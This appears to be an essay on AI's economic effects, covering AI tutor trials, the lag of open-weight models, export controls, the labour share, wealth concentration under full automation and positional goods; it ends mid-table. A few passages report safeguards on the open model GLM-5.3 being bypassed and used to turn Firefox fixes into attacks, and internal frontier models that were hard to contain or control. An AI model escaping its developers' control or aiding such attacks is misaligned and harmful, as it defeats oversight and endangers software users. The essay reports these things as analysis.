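Researchers reported three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026, and the results point in different directions.

In Sierra Leone, teachers led classes in using Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reported that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. A gain of that size would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Stronger pupils gained most, so a programme like this could widen gaps in attainment within classrooms while narrowing the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries. Google makes the tutor, so an independent replication would be valuable.

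A trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools used Khan Academy's online lessons with an added AI tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) found small gains, similar to those Khan Academy produces without the AI. Nearly all the pupils had access to the tutor, but they seldom opened it, and it added almost no benefit.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers courses taught by 30 instructors at an American university. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

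*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an earlier experiment in which Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot. They solved 48% more of the practice problems than their classmates, but scored 17% worse in an exam taken without the chatbot. They had apparently let it do the work, which is sensible for someone who only wants the answer but not for someone who needs to learn. A version that gave hints rather than answers largely avoided this harm. The teachers in Sierra Leone may have mattered as much as the software, because they made sure that pupils used it and could see how.

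Several of these results may not last. The Kenyan entrepreneurs used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and a better model would presumably give struggling ones fewer bad ideas to follow. If AI advice becomes reliable enough to follow blindly, how much people gain from it will depend less on their own judgement and more on whether they have the best model.

### How far behind open models are

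Open-weight models are convenient for measuring lag because a developer can't easily take back weights once it has published them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the day when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index of tests. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

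Kimi was only 64 days behind the best models when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. The lag then grew by a day each day, as it always does until a better open model comes out. The lag for users of open models therefore depends on how often new ones come out and how good each one is at launch.

Other measurements range from about two months to ten:

- Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used Epoch AI's own index and found an average of four months since January, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.
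- Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, looked only at hacking and computer security.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

The difference between public and private tests is a reason to distrust the lowest estimates, because developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without making it more useful. Analysts also disagree about the trend. The same analysis of 17 tests found that the gap was smallest around January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a single index, reports that the lag shrank from nearly ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months more recently.

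Even ten months is short compared with the decades that countries waited for the telephone. But few individuals can run the largest open models, which need far more memory than a home computer has. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a good home graphics card match the performance of frontier models within about a year. A company that can rent a powerful server is therefore a few months behind the best public models, while a hobbyist who runs models at home is perhaps a year behind.

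What a few months are worth depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so the leaders can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long:

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If progress sped up so that the length of tasks models can complete doubled every two months, the same lag of 4.4 months would mean that the leading models could complete tasks about 4.6 times as long as those the followers could. The gap in ability would grow even if the gap in months stayed the same. However, Mozilla found that open models had been improving faster than closed ones, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months.

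### Models that the public cannot use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but released it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. The organisations in Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

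The safety reason for this was strong. An attacker needs to find only one security flaw, while defenders must find as many as they can, write fixes and get people to install them. If both sides receive the same tool on the same day, attackers have an advantage, so defenders need to start earlier.

The benefits also reached people who never used Mythos, such as patients whose hospitals ran safer software because of it. But Anthropic decided which organisations could use the model, and everyone else had to hope that one of them would check the software they depended on. For most purposes, the wait for general access to a model of the same class was short. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

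The head start on hacking lasted about five months, until the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers distrust open ones. Researchers at Epoch AI, which has no such product to sell, used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

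A short lag is therefore good for a start-up in Nairobi that wants cheap AI and bad for a hospital that takes months to install updates. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 too, including those Anthropic left out. The case of GLM-5.3 supports both sides of the policy question of how much freedom developers should have to publish weights.

Every published figure for the lag compares open models with closed ones that the public can use. Raschka notes that the companies behind the closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer. Axios (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff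 at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Releasing a model that its own developer can't control would be reckless, so nobody should decide who gets access merely to preserve or end a lead. But a company that keeps such a model to itself can still use it for research, including work on the next model. Outsiders would then fall further behind without being able to measure the gap. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which weakens the argument for keeping it internal permanently.

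Restricting a model to a company's own staff would probably slow the followers as well. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and outsiders can't do this with a model they can't use. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, quoted an American official who considers distillation the main reason that Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

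### Governments that decide who gets access

The American government now has a say in who receives a model and when. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes what happened in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, legal limits on what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

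Early testing by someone other than the developer is a reasonable safeguard, since a company with a product to sell may overlook its dangers. The arrangement also lets American officials see what the models can do before everyone else, and cut off customers abroad who have no vote in the United States. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily tell whether officials are using it only for safety.

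Export controls on chips limit who can build or run powerful models in the first place. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China largely because it fears they would strengthen China's armed forces and its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Chinese developers had got around the limits by renting chips in data centres abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a new rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

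Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each new Kimi model is two months behind the best models at launch, as the last one was, and no other open model fills the gap, users would be two to eight months behind with a release every six months, or five on average. With a release every twelve months, they would be two to fourteen months behind, or eight on average. Because Moonshot gives its weights to anyone, a start-up in Nairobi that builds on Kimi would wait as long as the Chinese companies that the US government wants to slow down.

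## Who receives the income and wealth from AI

The income from AI can go to people who use it at work, to the owners of the companies that employ them, to the makers of models and chips, or to customers through lower prices. A start-up in Nairobi and a bank in New York may soon use AI of much the same quality, but similar access doesn't determine how the income is divided. People who live on wages will do well if employers still need them, or if they own part of whatever replaces them.

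### Workers' share of American income

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7% of what businesses outside farming produced, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The previous quarter's share, 52.8%, had also been a record low. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) notes that the share stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. If the share were still 63%, workers would earn about a fifth more in total from the same output (63 ÷ 52.7 ≈ 1.20).

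The Commerce Department measures employees' pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, including government and farms. That share was 49.6% in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which it is below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.4% and hourly pay by 0.7% after inflation, while nonfinancial companies' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7%. Workers earned slightly more per hour, but most of the extra output went to others.

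The labour share also doesn't distinguish between high and low pay, so an AI researcher's million-dollar salary counts as labour income just as a cleaner's wage does. As econjared points out in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, the share could rise because the highest earners were doing better while low earners fell behind.

AI is probably not the main cause of the labour share's fall so far. The decline began around 2000, two decades before ChatGPT. In *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026), Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said the productivity gains behind the record low came largely from ordinary automation, cautious hiring and capital spending. But he saw nothing to stop the share falling below 50% if the gains stay concentrated.

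The New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) compares the latest fall with earlier ones. The labour share usually rises in a recession and falls in the recovery, and it followed the same pattern in the pandemic. The paper finds that the share fell in 1999–2004, 2007–2012 and 2019–2024 because industries paid workers a smaller part of their output. Almost none of the fall came from business moving towards industries that spend a smaller part of their output on staff, as would happen if hospitals shrank and car factories grew.

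This counts against the idea that a few AI companies with small staffs and very large sales lowered the average, at least up to 2024. AI could still be a cause within other industries. Garga and Olivei (2026), in *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline*, found that technology played some role in the recent fall, and found less evidence that firms had gained more power over prices. But "technology" here includes warehouse robots and ordinary software, so their result doesn't show how much AI contributed.

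### Who gained from rising share prices

American share prices have risen a great deal since the end of 2022, partly because investors expect AI to be profitable. In 2023, the richest 1% of households owned 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% owned 39%, the next 40% owned 6%, and the poorer half owned 1%, according to Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

If all shares rose by the same percentage and added $1 trillion to their owners' wealth, the richest 1% would gain $540 billion and the poorer half would gain $10 billion. The United States has roughly 130 million households, so that is about $415,000 for each household in the richest 1% and $150 for each in the poorer half.

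Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, said in a July speech that the poorer half of households hold less than 3% of wealth and the richest thousandth hold 15% (Barr 2026, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*). An average household in the richest thousandth therefore has at least 2,500 times as much as an average household in the poorer half. The figures come from the Federal Reserve's accounts of household wealth, which cover wealth of every kind, including homes.

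According to Trammell, homes make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and an AI boom does little to raise the value of an ordinary house in Kansas City. About 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022.

Even people who own shares missed some of the largest gains, because the fastest-growing AI companies were private and only large investors, founders and employees could own them directly. Private companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time Trammell wrote. Anthropic was already worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price when it went public. A teacher with a retirement fund could have shared in the earlier rise only indirectly, for example through shares in Amazon or Google.

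### Jobs and wages so far

Barr said in July that there was little evidence of AI destroying jobs across the economy. He cited a survey of corporate executives by Baslandze and colleagues and a study of job advertisements by Liu and Webber, both from March 2026. He also cited evidence from Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, that AI may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations. His assessment was similar in November. Reuters reports that he saw relatively little displacement and some evidence of AI adding jobs, but also signs that it was replacing younger, less experienced workers in some sectors.

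These findings are compatible. An accounting firm that gives its junior work to AI can stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off. Total employment then hardly changes at first, and layoff counts don't include the graduates the firm would have hired. It therefore makes sense to look for early effects in the hiring of young people, although firms that hired too many people after the pandemic would also have cut back there first.

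Barr describes an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which college-educated professionals wrote short reports and analyses, first alone and then with AI. AI cut the time they took by 40% and raised the quality of their work by 18%, and people who had done worst alone improved most. Along with the earlier trial in customer support, this suggests that AI can make workers' output more equal, but there is less evidence on how it affects their pay.

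Even if AI makes workers' performance more equal, it may not make their pay more equal. An employer who finds that a beginner with AI does as well as a veteran could narrow the wage gap by paying the beginner more. The employer could also narrow it by no longer paying the veteran extra, which would make neither worker better off.

People with more education also use AI more. In the Federal Reserve's latest household survey, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used it in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with no more than a high school education. The less educated workers are falling behind if AI mostly makes its users more productive, but they may be better off if it mostly replaces its users' work.

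### How wage gaps could narrow while wealth gaps widen

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), shows how AI could make wages more equal and wealth less equal. It uses survey data on 28,588 British workers to identify who does the kinds of work AI could do. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income had jobs highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th percentile. Earlier automation had mainly replaced routine work lower down the income scale.

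They put these workers into a model of the British economy in which AI has three effects:

1. It takes over tasks, which lowers wages in exposed jobs.
2. It makes capital more profitable, which helps people with investments.
3. It makes the whole economy more productive, which raises wages generally.

They assumed that AI would spread on about the same scale as earlier automation. The Gini coefficients in the model, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

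| Technology | Wage inequality | Wealth inequality |
|---|---|---|
| AI | down 1.73 | up 7.18 |
| Earlier routine automation | up 2.05 | up 6.89 |

AI can narrow the gap in wages while widening the gap in total income. Suppose a lawyer earns £150,000 and has £1 million invested at 5%, for a total income of £200,000, while a cleaner earns £20,000 and has no savings. AI cuts the lawyer's pay by 10% and raises the cleaner's by 2%, so the gap between their wages shrinks. But if AI also raises the return on investments from 5% to 7%, the lawyer's total income rises to £205,000 and the cleaner's to £20,400, so the gap between their total incomes grows from £180,000 to £184,600.

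The fall in wage inequality is less certain than the rise in wealth inequality. The main version of the model assumes that exposure to AI means replacement by AI. When Rockall and colleagues allowed AI to make well-paid workers more productive as well, those workers lost less, poorer workers gained less or even lost, and the wage gap did not necessarily shrink. Wealth inequality still rose, because the increase depends on who owns investments. It rose more when they let firms choose how much AI to adopt, since firms save most by automating expensive work.

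### When machines stop needing workers

The IMF model covers a technology that takes over some tasks. If machines could do nearly all tasks, the effect on wages would depend on how easily capital can replace labour.

Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (the Greek letter sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of using machines, firms respond by using about σ% more machines per worker. A low σ means that machines are little use without people. A common way to put this into a formula is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

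Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much capital matters. If competition makes firms pay for each machine and each hour of work what one more of it would add to output, the shares of income follow:

capital share ÷ labour share = [a ÷ (1 − a)] × (K ÷ L)^ρ

If a country's capital share is 40%, the ratio on the left is 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.667. Giving each worker ten times as much capital multiplies that ratio by 10^ρ.

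- If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.067. The capital share is 0.067 ÷ 1.067, or about 6%.
- If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and the ratio rises to 2.11. The capital share is 2.11 ÷ 3.11, or about 68%.

The same increase in capital almost wipes out the owners' share in one case and gives them two thirds of everything in the other. When σ is exactly 1, the shares never change. The formula also gives the amounts of money, compared with the starting point:

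| σ | Capital share | Total output | Total wages | Total income of owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 0.24 times |
| 1 | 40% | 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 68% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 5.9 times |

Wages rise in every row of the table, even where workers' share of income collapses. Nordhaus's model of AI-driven growth has the same property. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) quotes his conclusion that "Capital eventually gets virtually all the cake", while the small amount left for labour keeps growing quickly.

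But AI might be worse for workers than the formula implies, because the formula only covers adding more machines of the same kind. AI also lets machines do jobs that only people could do before, which can push wages down. If a robot can do a day's cleaning for $5, nobody has a financial reason to pay a person much more than $5 for the same work, however many robots there are. This is the extreme case of the formula, in which σ is infinite.

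### Trammell and Patel's argument

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until something like a major war interrupts the process. This requires returns on capital to stay high as it accumulates, which means that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, must be above 1.

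Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They give several reasons to think σ has been below 1. Countries with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares than other countries at the same level of technology. Inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. The richest economies have also grown at a fairly steady rate for centuries. If machines had been good substitutes for people, growth should have sped up with each new technology, because machines could have produced more machines without needing more workers.

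*Full automation* means that machines can provide a close substitute for everything people now pay other people to do, and that such machines are plentiful. An extra robot, unlike an extra hammer, would then be useful even with no worker available to use it, and the owners' share of income would rise towards 100%.

Under full automation, income would be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held their wealth in the same fund of all the country's capital, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75. But the capital that AI makes more productive belongs mostly to companies, and share ownership is more concentrated than home ownership.

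The Gini coefficient for shares can be worked out from the ownership figures above. Line up households from the fewest shares to the most, and draw a curve showing what fraction of all shares the poorest 10%, 20% and so on own together. If everyone owned the same, the curve would be a straight diagonal. The Gini coefficient is 1 minus twice the area under the curve, which gives the same answer as the formula using the average gap between two people. Each strip's area is its width times its average height:

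| Group | Width | Owned before this group | Owned including this group | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Next 40% | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.0160 |
| Next 9% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.0239 |
| Richest 1% | 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.0073 |

The areas add up to about 0.05, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 0.9. The true figure is probably higher, because this calculation treats everyone within a group as owning the same amount, even though a billionaire owns far more than someone who has only just reached the top 1%. The highest Gini coefficient for income that Trammell and Patel found for any country in any year was 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

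They expect inequality to keep growing from there. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 80% of her returns while the other reinvests 40%. If investments pay 5% a year, their fortunes grow by 4% and 2% a year, and the first person is twice as rich as the second after about 36 years. If full automation raises returns to 50%, their fortunes grow by 40% and 20% a year, and she is twice as rich after four and a half years. Large investors may also get better returns, because only they can buy into promising private companies or afford to investigate them.

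Willingness to take risks also affects who ends up with the wealth. If a repeated bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise, someone who stakes everything each time has the highest average winnings but will almost certainly lose everything. Under the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, they would stake 20% of their wealth each time. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saved at the same rate and could buy the same investments, people who roughly followed this rule would eventually own nearly everything.

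People now tend to earn wages first and live on savings later, so each generation of workers can become owners. Without wages, the young would lose this way of catching up, and a child's wealth would depend on how much her parents had and how much of it they passed on.

If machines that stay under the control of whoever produces them do nearly all the work, a person who holds 1% of the world's resources shortly after human-level AI arrives, and who reinvests patiently, might hold about 1% for a very long time. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, considered this plausible but far from certain. It would break with history, since somebody who controlled 1% of the world's wealth a thousand years ago had little predictable influence on today's world. Christiano thinks the main reason is that the most valuable resource has always been people,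 and nobody can control what the next generation will want or do.

### The end of catch-up growth

The same mechanism applies between countries. Trammell and Patel say that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest over roughly the past 75 years. Comin and Mestieri's longer record shows the gap widening, but countries that did catch up, such as South Korea, relied on having many workers with too little equipment. A sewing machine earns its owner more where workers lack one than where everyone already has one, so investors bring machines to those workers, and wages rise.

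Companies with fully automated factories would have no reason to build them where wages are low, and could instead build near customers or cheap power. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, conclude that countries' relative incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. A country with a tenth of America's capital per person would stay at about a tenth of America's income per person. If both countries became twenty times richer, people in the poorer one would have about twice the income Americans have now, but still only about a tenth of what Americans would have by then.

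Natural resources can bring a country some of the income from AI. American firms are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

AI could also help poor countries grow very fast before any of this happens, as Amodei hopes. The two predictions conflict only if they describe the same period. If a decade of faster catch-up came first, how much capital a country's people accumulated during it would matter long after it ended.

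Athey and Scott Morton analyse a further problem for countries that import AI. In their model, firms in a country that makes no AI buy it from a foreign company, cut their costs and lay off workers, who then move into other services and push down wages there. If several foreign suppliers compete, AI is cheap and local customers get lower prices, but a single supplier can charge nearly as much as the workers used to cost.

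A call centre might spend $1 million a year on staff for work that AI could do at a real cost of $100,000. Competing AI suppliers would have to charge about $100,000, and competition among call centres would pass most of the saving to customers. A foreign monopolist could charge $950,000, and the call centre would still switch to save $50,000. The staff would lose their jobs in either case, but under the monopoly customers would gain next to nothing, and $850,000 would leave the country each year as profit.

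In such a case, a higher price for AI doesn't protect the workers it replaces. They lose when the AI arrives and again when its owner keeps the savings. Athey and Scott Morton add that capping one kind of fee is not enough, because if a government limits what the supplier charges per use, the supplier can raise the charge for access instead.

### Whether labour stays scarce

Trammell and Patel's argument depends on machines becoming able to replace nearly all labour. If some important work still needs people, AI could even raise workers' share of income. Suppose a household spends $50 of every $100 on machine-made goods and $50 on human care, and the price of the goods then falls by 90%. If the household buys three times as many goods as before, it spends $15 on them and has $85 left for care. If it buys fifteen times as many, it spends $75 on them and has only $25 left for care.

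Manufactured food and clothing have mostly behaved like the first case, since people want only so much of them. Trammell and Patel expect an economy of capable robots to behave like the second, because there would always be something new to buy.

Some jobs might survive because customers want a person, as with athletes, actors and perhaps nurses. Full automation in their sense can happen even if such jobs remain, provided that machine-made alternatives are good enough that people don't shift most of their spending to the human versions as everything else gets cheaper. Many people would pay to watch humans play football, but they seem unlikely to spend most of their income on it. Unless they did, human workers would receive only a small share of total income.

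It is uncertain when AI will fully automate human work. Trammell and Patel cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose combined forecast was just after 2100, with a 25% chance by 2058. These dates may be too late, because the researchers answered before most of the recent progress in AI. Until full automation arrives, wages could rise sharply for the people who do the remaining human work, which would give employers a strong reason to automate those jobs next.

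### Whether competition shares the gains

AI companies may compete their profits away. Barr describes one possible future in which AI becomes "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", and another in which a few firms dominate and most of the returns go to their owners. The narrow lead of the best closed models over open ones makes the first more likely. But Barr cites work by Korinek and Jai Vipra on the advantages of scale in data and computing, and adds that AI can speed up the development of better AI, which could help the leading firms extend their lead.

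Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value they create, which suggests that competition usually passes most of the gains on to others eventually. Railways made less money for their owners than for the people who traded goods that trains could now carry. Daco notes that a few technology companies took the early gains in the 1990s, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose afterwards.

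Wages rose with earlier software because the companies using it still needed workers. Suppose instead that an accountant costs her firm $60,000 a year and AI can do her job for $1,000. Competition between AI companies keeps the price at $1,000, so they make little profit. The accounting firm's owners keep the $59,000 a year they save, unless strong rivals force the firm to lower its fees. In that case the gain goes to its clients, who may be ordinary households or the owners of other businesses. The accountant gets a share only to the extent that she buys accounting services or owns a business.

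Competition therefore helps people a lot as customers, but much less if their income has disappeared. It also moves some profit to the owners of things that AI needs and competitors can't easily supply, such as advanced chips, well-placed land and electricity. Even without AI monopolies, close to 100% of income could still go to owners of capital.

### Whether unequal wealth matters if everyone can consume

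Some economists object that consumption, meaning what people use up, is a better measure of inequality than wealth, because a billionaire can reinvest nearly all her income. For example, a woman with $1 billion that earns 5% a year receives $50 million. If she reinvests 99% of it, she lives on $500,000. Someone who owns nothing but receives and spends $50,000 a year consumes a tenth as much as she does, even though their wealth differs by $1 billion.

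Wealth could have a Gini coefficient of 0.9 without mass poverty. If the economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of its output would equal everything it produces today, so a small tax could support everyone in comfort.

But the comparison assumes that somebody pays the second person $50,000. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and full automation would leave them with neither wages nor dividends. They would depend on a government or generous owners for the money. The billionaire also keeps the $49.5 million she doesn't spend, and could later use it to buy a newspaper or fund a political campaign.

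### Whether ownership survives

Trammell and Patel assume that today's owners keep what they own. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, replied to their essay that it is more likely that AIs will own the capital and the human share will fall to roughly zero. He argues that rapid technological change creates new kinds of assets, which AIs would understand better and sooner than people would. A family that bought shares in every listed company in 1900 would have owned railways and steelworks, but would have had to keep buying to own part of the computer industry. If new industries appeared every month, an investor who tried to keep buying into them in competition with AI traders could own a shrinking share of the world's wealth even if no one took anything from her.

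Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, objects that property exists because courts and police enforce it. He sees no reason why an AI far more capable than any of them would respect it, and he thinks a legal claim against such an AI would be futile.

Whether either objection succeeds depends on who controls the AIs. If the AIs reliably do what their owners want, they will also protect their owners' property, and Trammell and Patel's reasoning applies. That assumption is less safe than it looked when the essay appeared, because Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly found their most powerful internal models hard to control. If control fails, how shares are distributed among people will matter very little.

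People could also make the assumption false. If half of households together owned 1% of the shares, they would have an obvious reason to vote for taking some from the other half. Governments have seized property on a large scale in wars and revolutions. Very rich owners can foresee this, so they have a reason to care who controls the government as well as who controls the AI.

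## Positional goods, whose value depends on what others have

An economy a hundred times the size of today's could give everyone medicine and a comfortable home, but it couldn't give everyone an empty beach or the best job in the country. Economists call things like the last two *positional goods*. The more people want these goods, the less AI can satisfy them just by producing more.

### What growth cannot supply

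The term "positional goods" comes from *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), by the British economist Fred Hirsch. In the part that explains the idea, *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, Hirsch argued that no amount of growth can satisfy everyone's desire for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership.

Hirsch divided the economy in two. The material economy produces things like shoes and refrigerators, which workers can keep producing faster without lowering their quality. The positional economy covers whatever is "scarce in some absolute or socially imposed sense", or gets worse as more people use it. Tyssedal (2025) writes in *What is a positional good?* that Hirsch drew on the economist Roy Harrod, who had listed pleasures that only a minority could ever have, such as old masterpieces, homes in the choicest part of New York, and mansions with a large staff. Robots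 might one day replace the staff, which would take the mansions off Harrod's list, but they can't create more land in Manhattan.

Some positional goods are scarce because their supply is fixed. The number of beaches is limited, and a quiet one stops being quiet once enough people find it. Others are scarce because they consist in ranking above other people. Freiman (2014), in *Priority and Position*, recalls that the soprano Maria Callas demanded that every opera house pay her one dollar more than its next-best-paid singer. An opera house could not have met that demand for two singers at once, even if it had doubled everyone's wages.

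Hirsch expected one of three things to happen when too many people want the same positional good. They may crowd in and spoil it, as when each new ring of suburbs cuts the last one off from the countryside. They may bid against each other, so that the good goes to the richest, as with holiday land. Or the people who control access may raise the entry requirements, for example by asking for a master's degree for a job that used to require a bachelor's. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

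Growth may make these contests fiercer. Holt (2016), in *Three Distributive Problems of the Twenty First Century*, argues that because people can use only so much food and so many washing machines, they spend a growing share of their income competing for land and elite jobs as they get richer. That is plausible, but it assumes that manufacturers will run out of new things to sell, which Trammell and Patel doubt.

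Hirsch probably classed too many goods as positional. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, points out that only 500 people can run Fortune 500 companies, but neither the number of companies nor the number of good jobs in each is fixed. Tyssedal, who defends Hirsch, concedes that competition for positional goods, which Hirsch called a zero-sum game, is only roughly zero-sum when the supply can grow a little, as it can for houses in a pleasant suburb.

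### Amounts that add up to zero

The economist Ugo Pagano would use the term "positional goods" only for goods that consist in rank. *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development* contrasts these with a beach, which people could share equally and each could enjoy without the others. A person can come first only if somebody else comes lower, and can give orders only if somebody else has to take them.

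Vatiero's *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods* builds on Pagano's work to express the difference in three equations. In these equations, x₁ is the amount the first person has, x₂ is the amount the second has, and so on up to xₙ for the last person. X is the total supply.

- **Private good:** x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X. If a bakery makes ten loaves and one customer takes six, four are left for everyone else.
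- **Public good:** x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = X. Everyone who lives behind a flood wall gets the protection of the whole wall.
- **Positional good:** x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = 0. If one football team is three points ahead of another, the other is three points behind, and 3 + (−3) = 0.

The last equation works well for two people, such as a master and a servant, but less well for a ruler and a nation. Pagano allows for goods where one person's positive amount comes with an equal negative amount for each other person. If one resident of a village of 100 becomes its lord, his +1 comes with −1 for each of the other 99, for a total of −98.

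Even when the amounts cancel out, the benefit to one person may not equal the harm to another. Vatiero assumes that a positive amount feels good and a negative amount feels bad, but the two feelings need not be equally strong. A tenant who loses her home in a court case may suffer far more than her landlord gains.

### What the contest costs

In the Middle Ages, rich families in the Tuscan town of San Gimignano built about 80 towers. Pagano and Vatiero (2018), in *Positional goods and legal orderings*, say that the towers were unfit to live in or to defend, and that the families built them to display their power and wealth. Neighbouring towers stood about a brick's width apart. According to Vatiero, the families left this gap because sharing a wall would have made towers cheaper, so families who could not pay for a whole tower could have had one too.

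If two families each add ten metres to their towers, the difference in height stays the same, but both have to pay for the stone and the masons. Any gain in rank for one family is still a loss for the other, while the cost of competing keeps rising.

Markets supply too much of positional goods because buyers don't have to pay for the harm they do to rivals. Suppose a tower costs 100 gold coins to build, is worth 150 to the family that builds it, and makes the neighbours worse off by 80. The family builds it and gains 50, but the town as a whole loses 30. Vatiero argues that an efficient price would include both the building costs and the neighbours' loss. Here that price would be 180 coins, so the family would not build the tower.

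People competing for rank may also give up something they value more. Pagano and Vatiero describe two workers, Robinson and Friday, who can each choose a safe job or a dangerous one with higher pay. Suppose the safe job is worth 100 to each of them. The dangerous job pays 110, but the risk of injury is as bad as losing 20, so it is worth only 90. If rank doesn't matter, both choose safety. Now suppose that being the better-paid of the two is worth an extra 15 and being the worse-paid costs 15:

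| | Friday takes the safe job | Friday takes the dangerous job |
|---|---|---|
| **Robinson takes the safe job** | 100 each | Robinson 85, Friday 105 |
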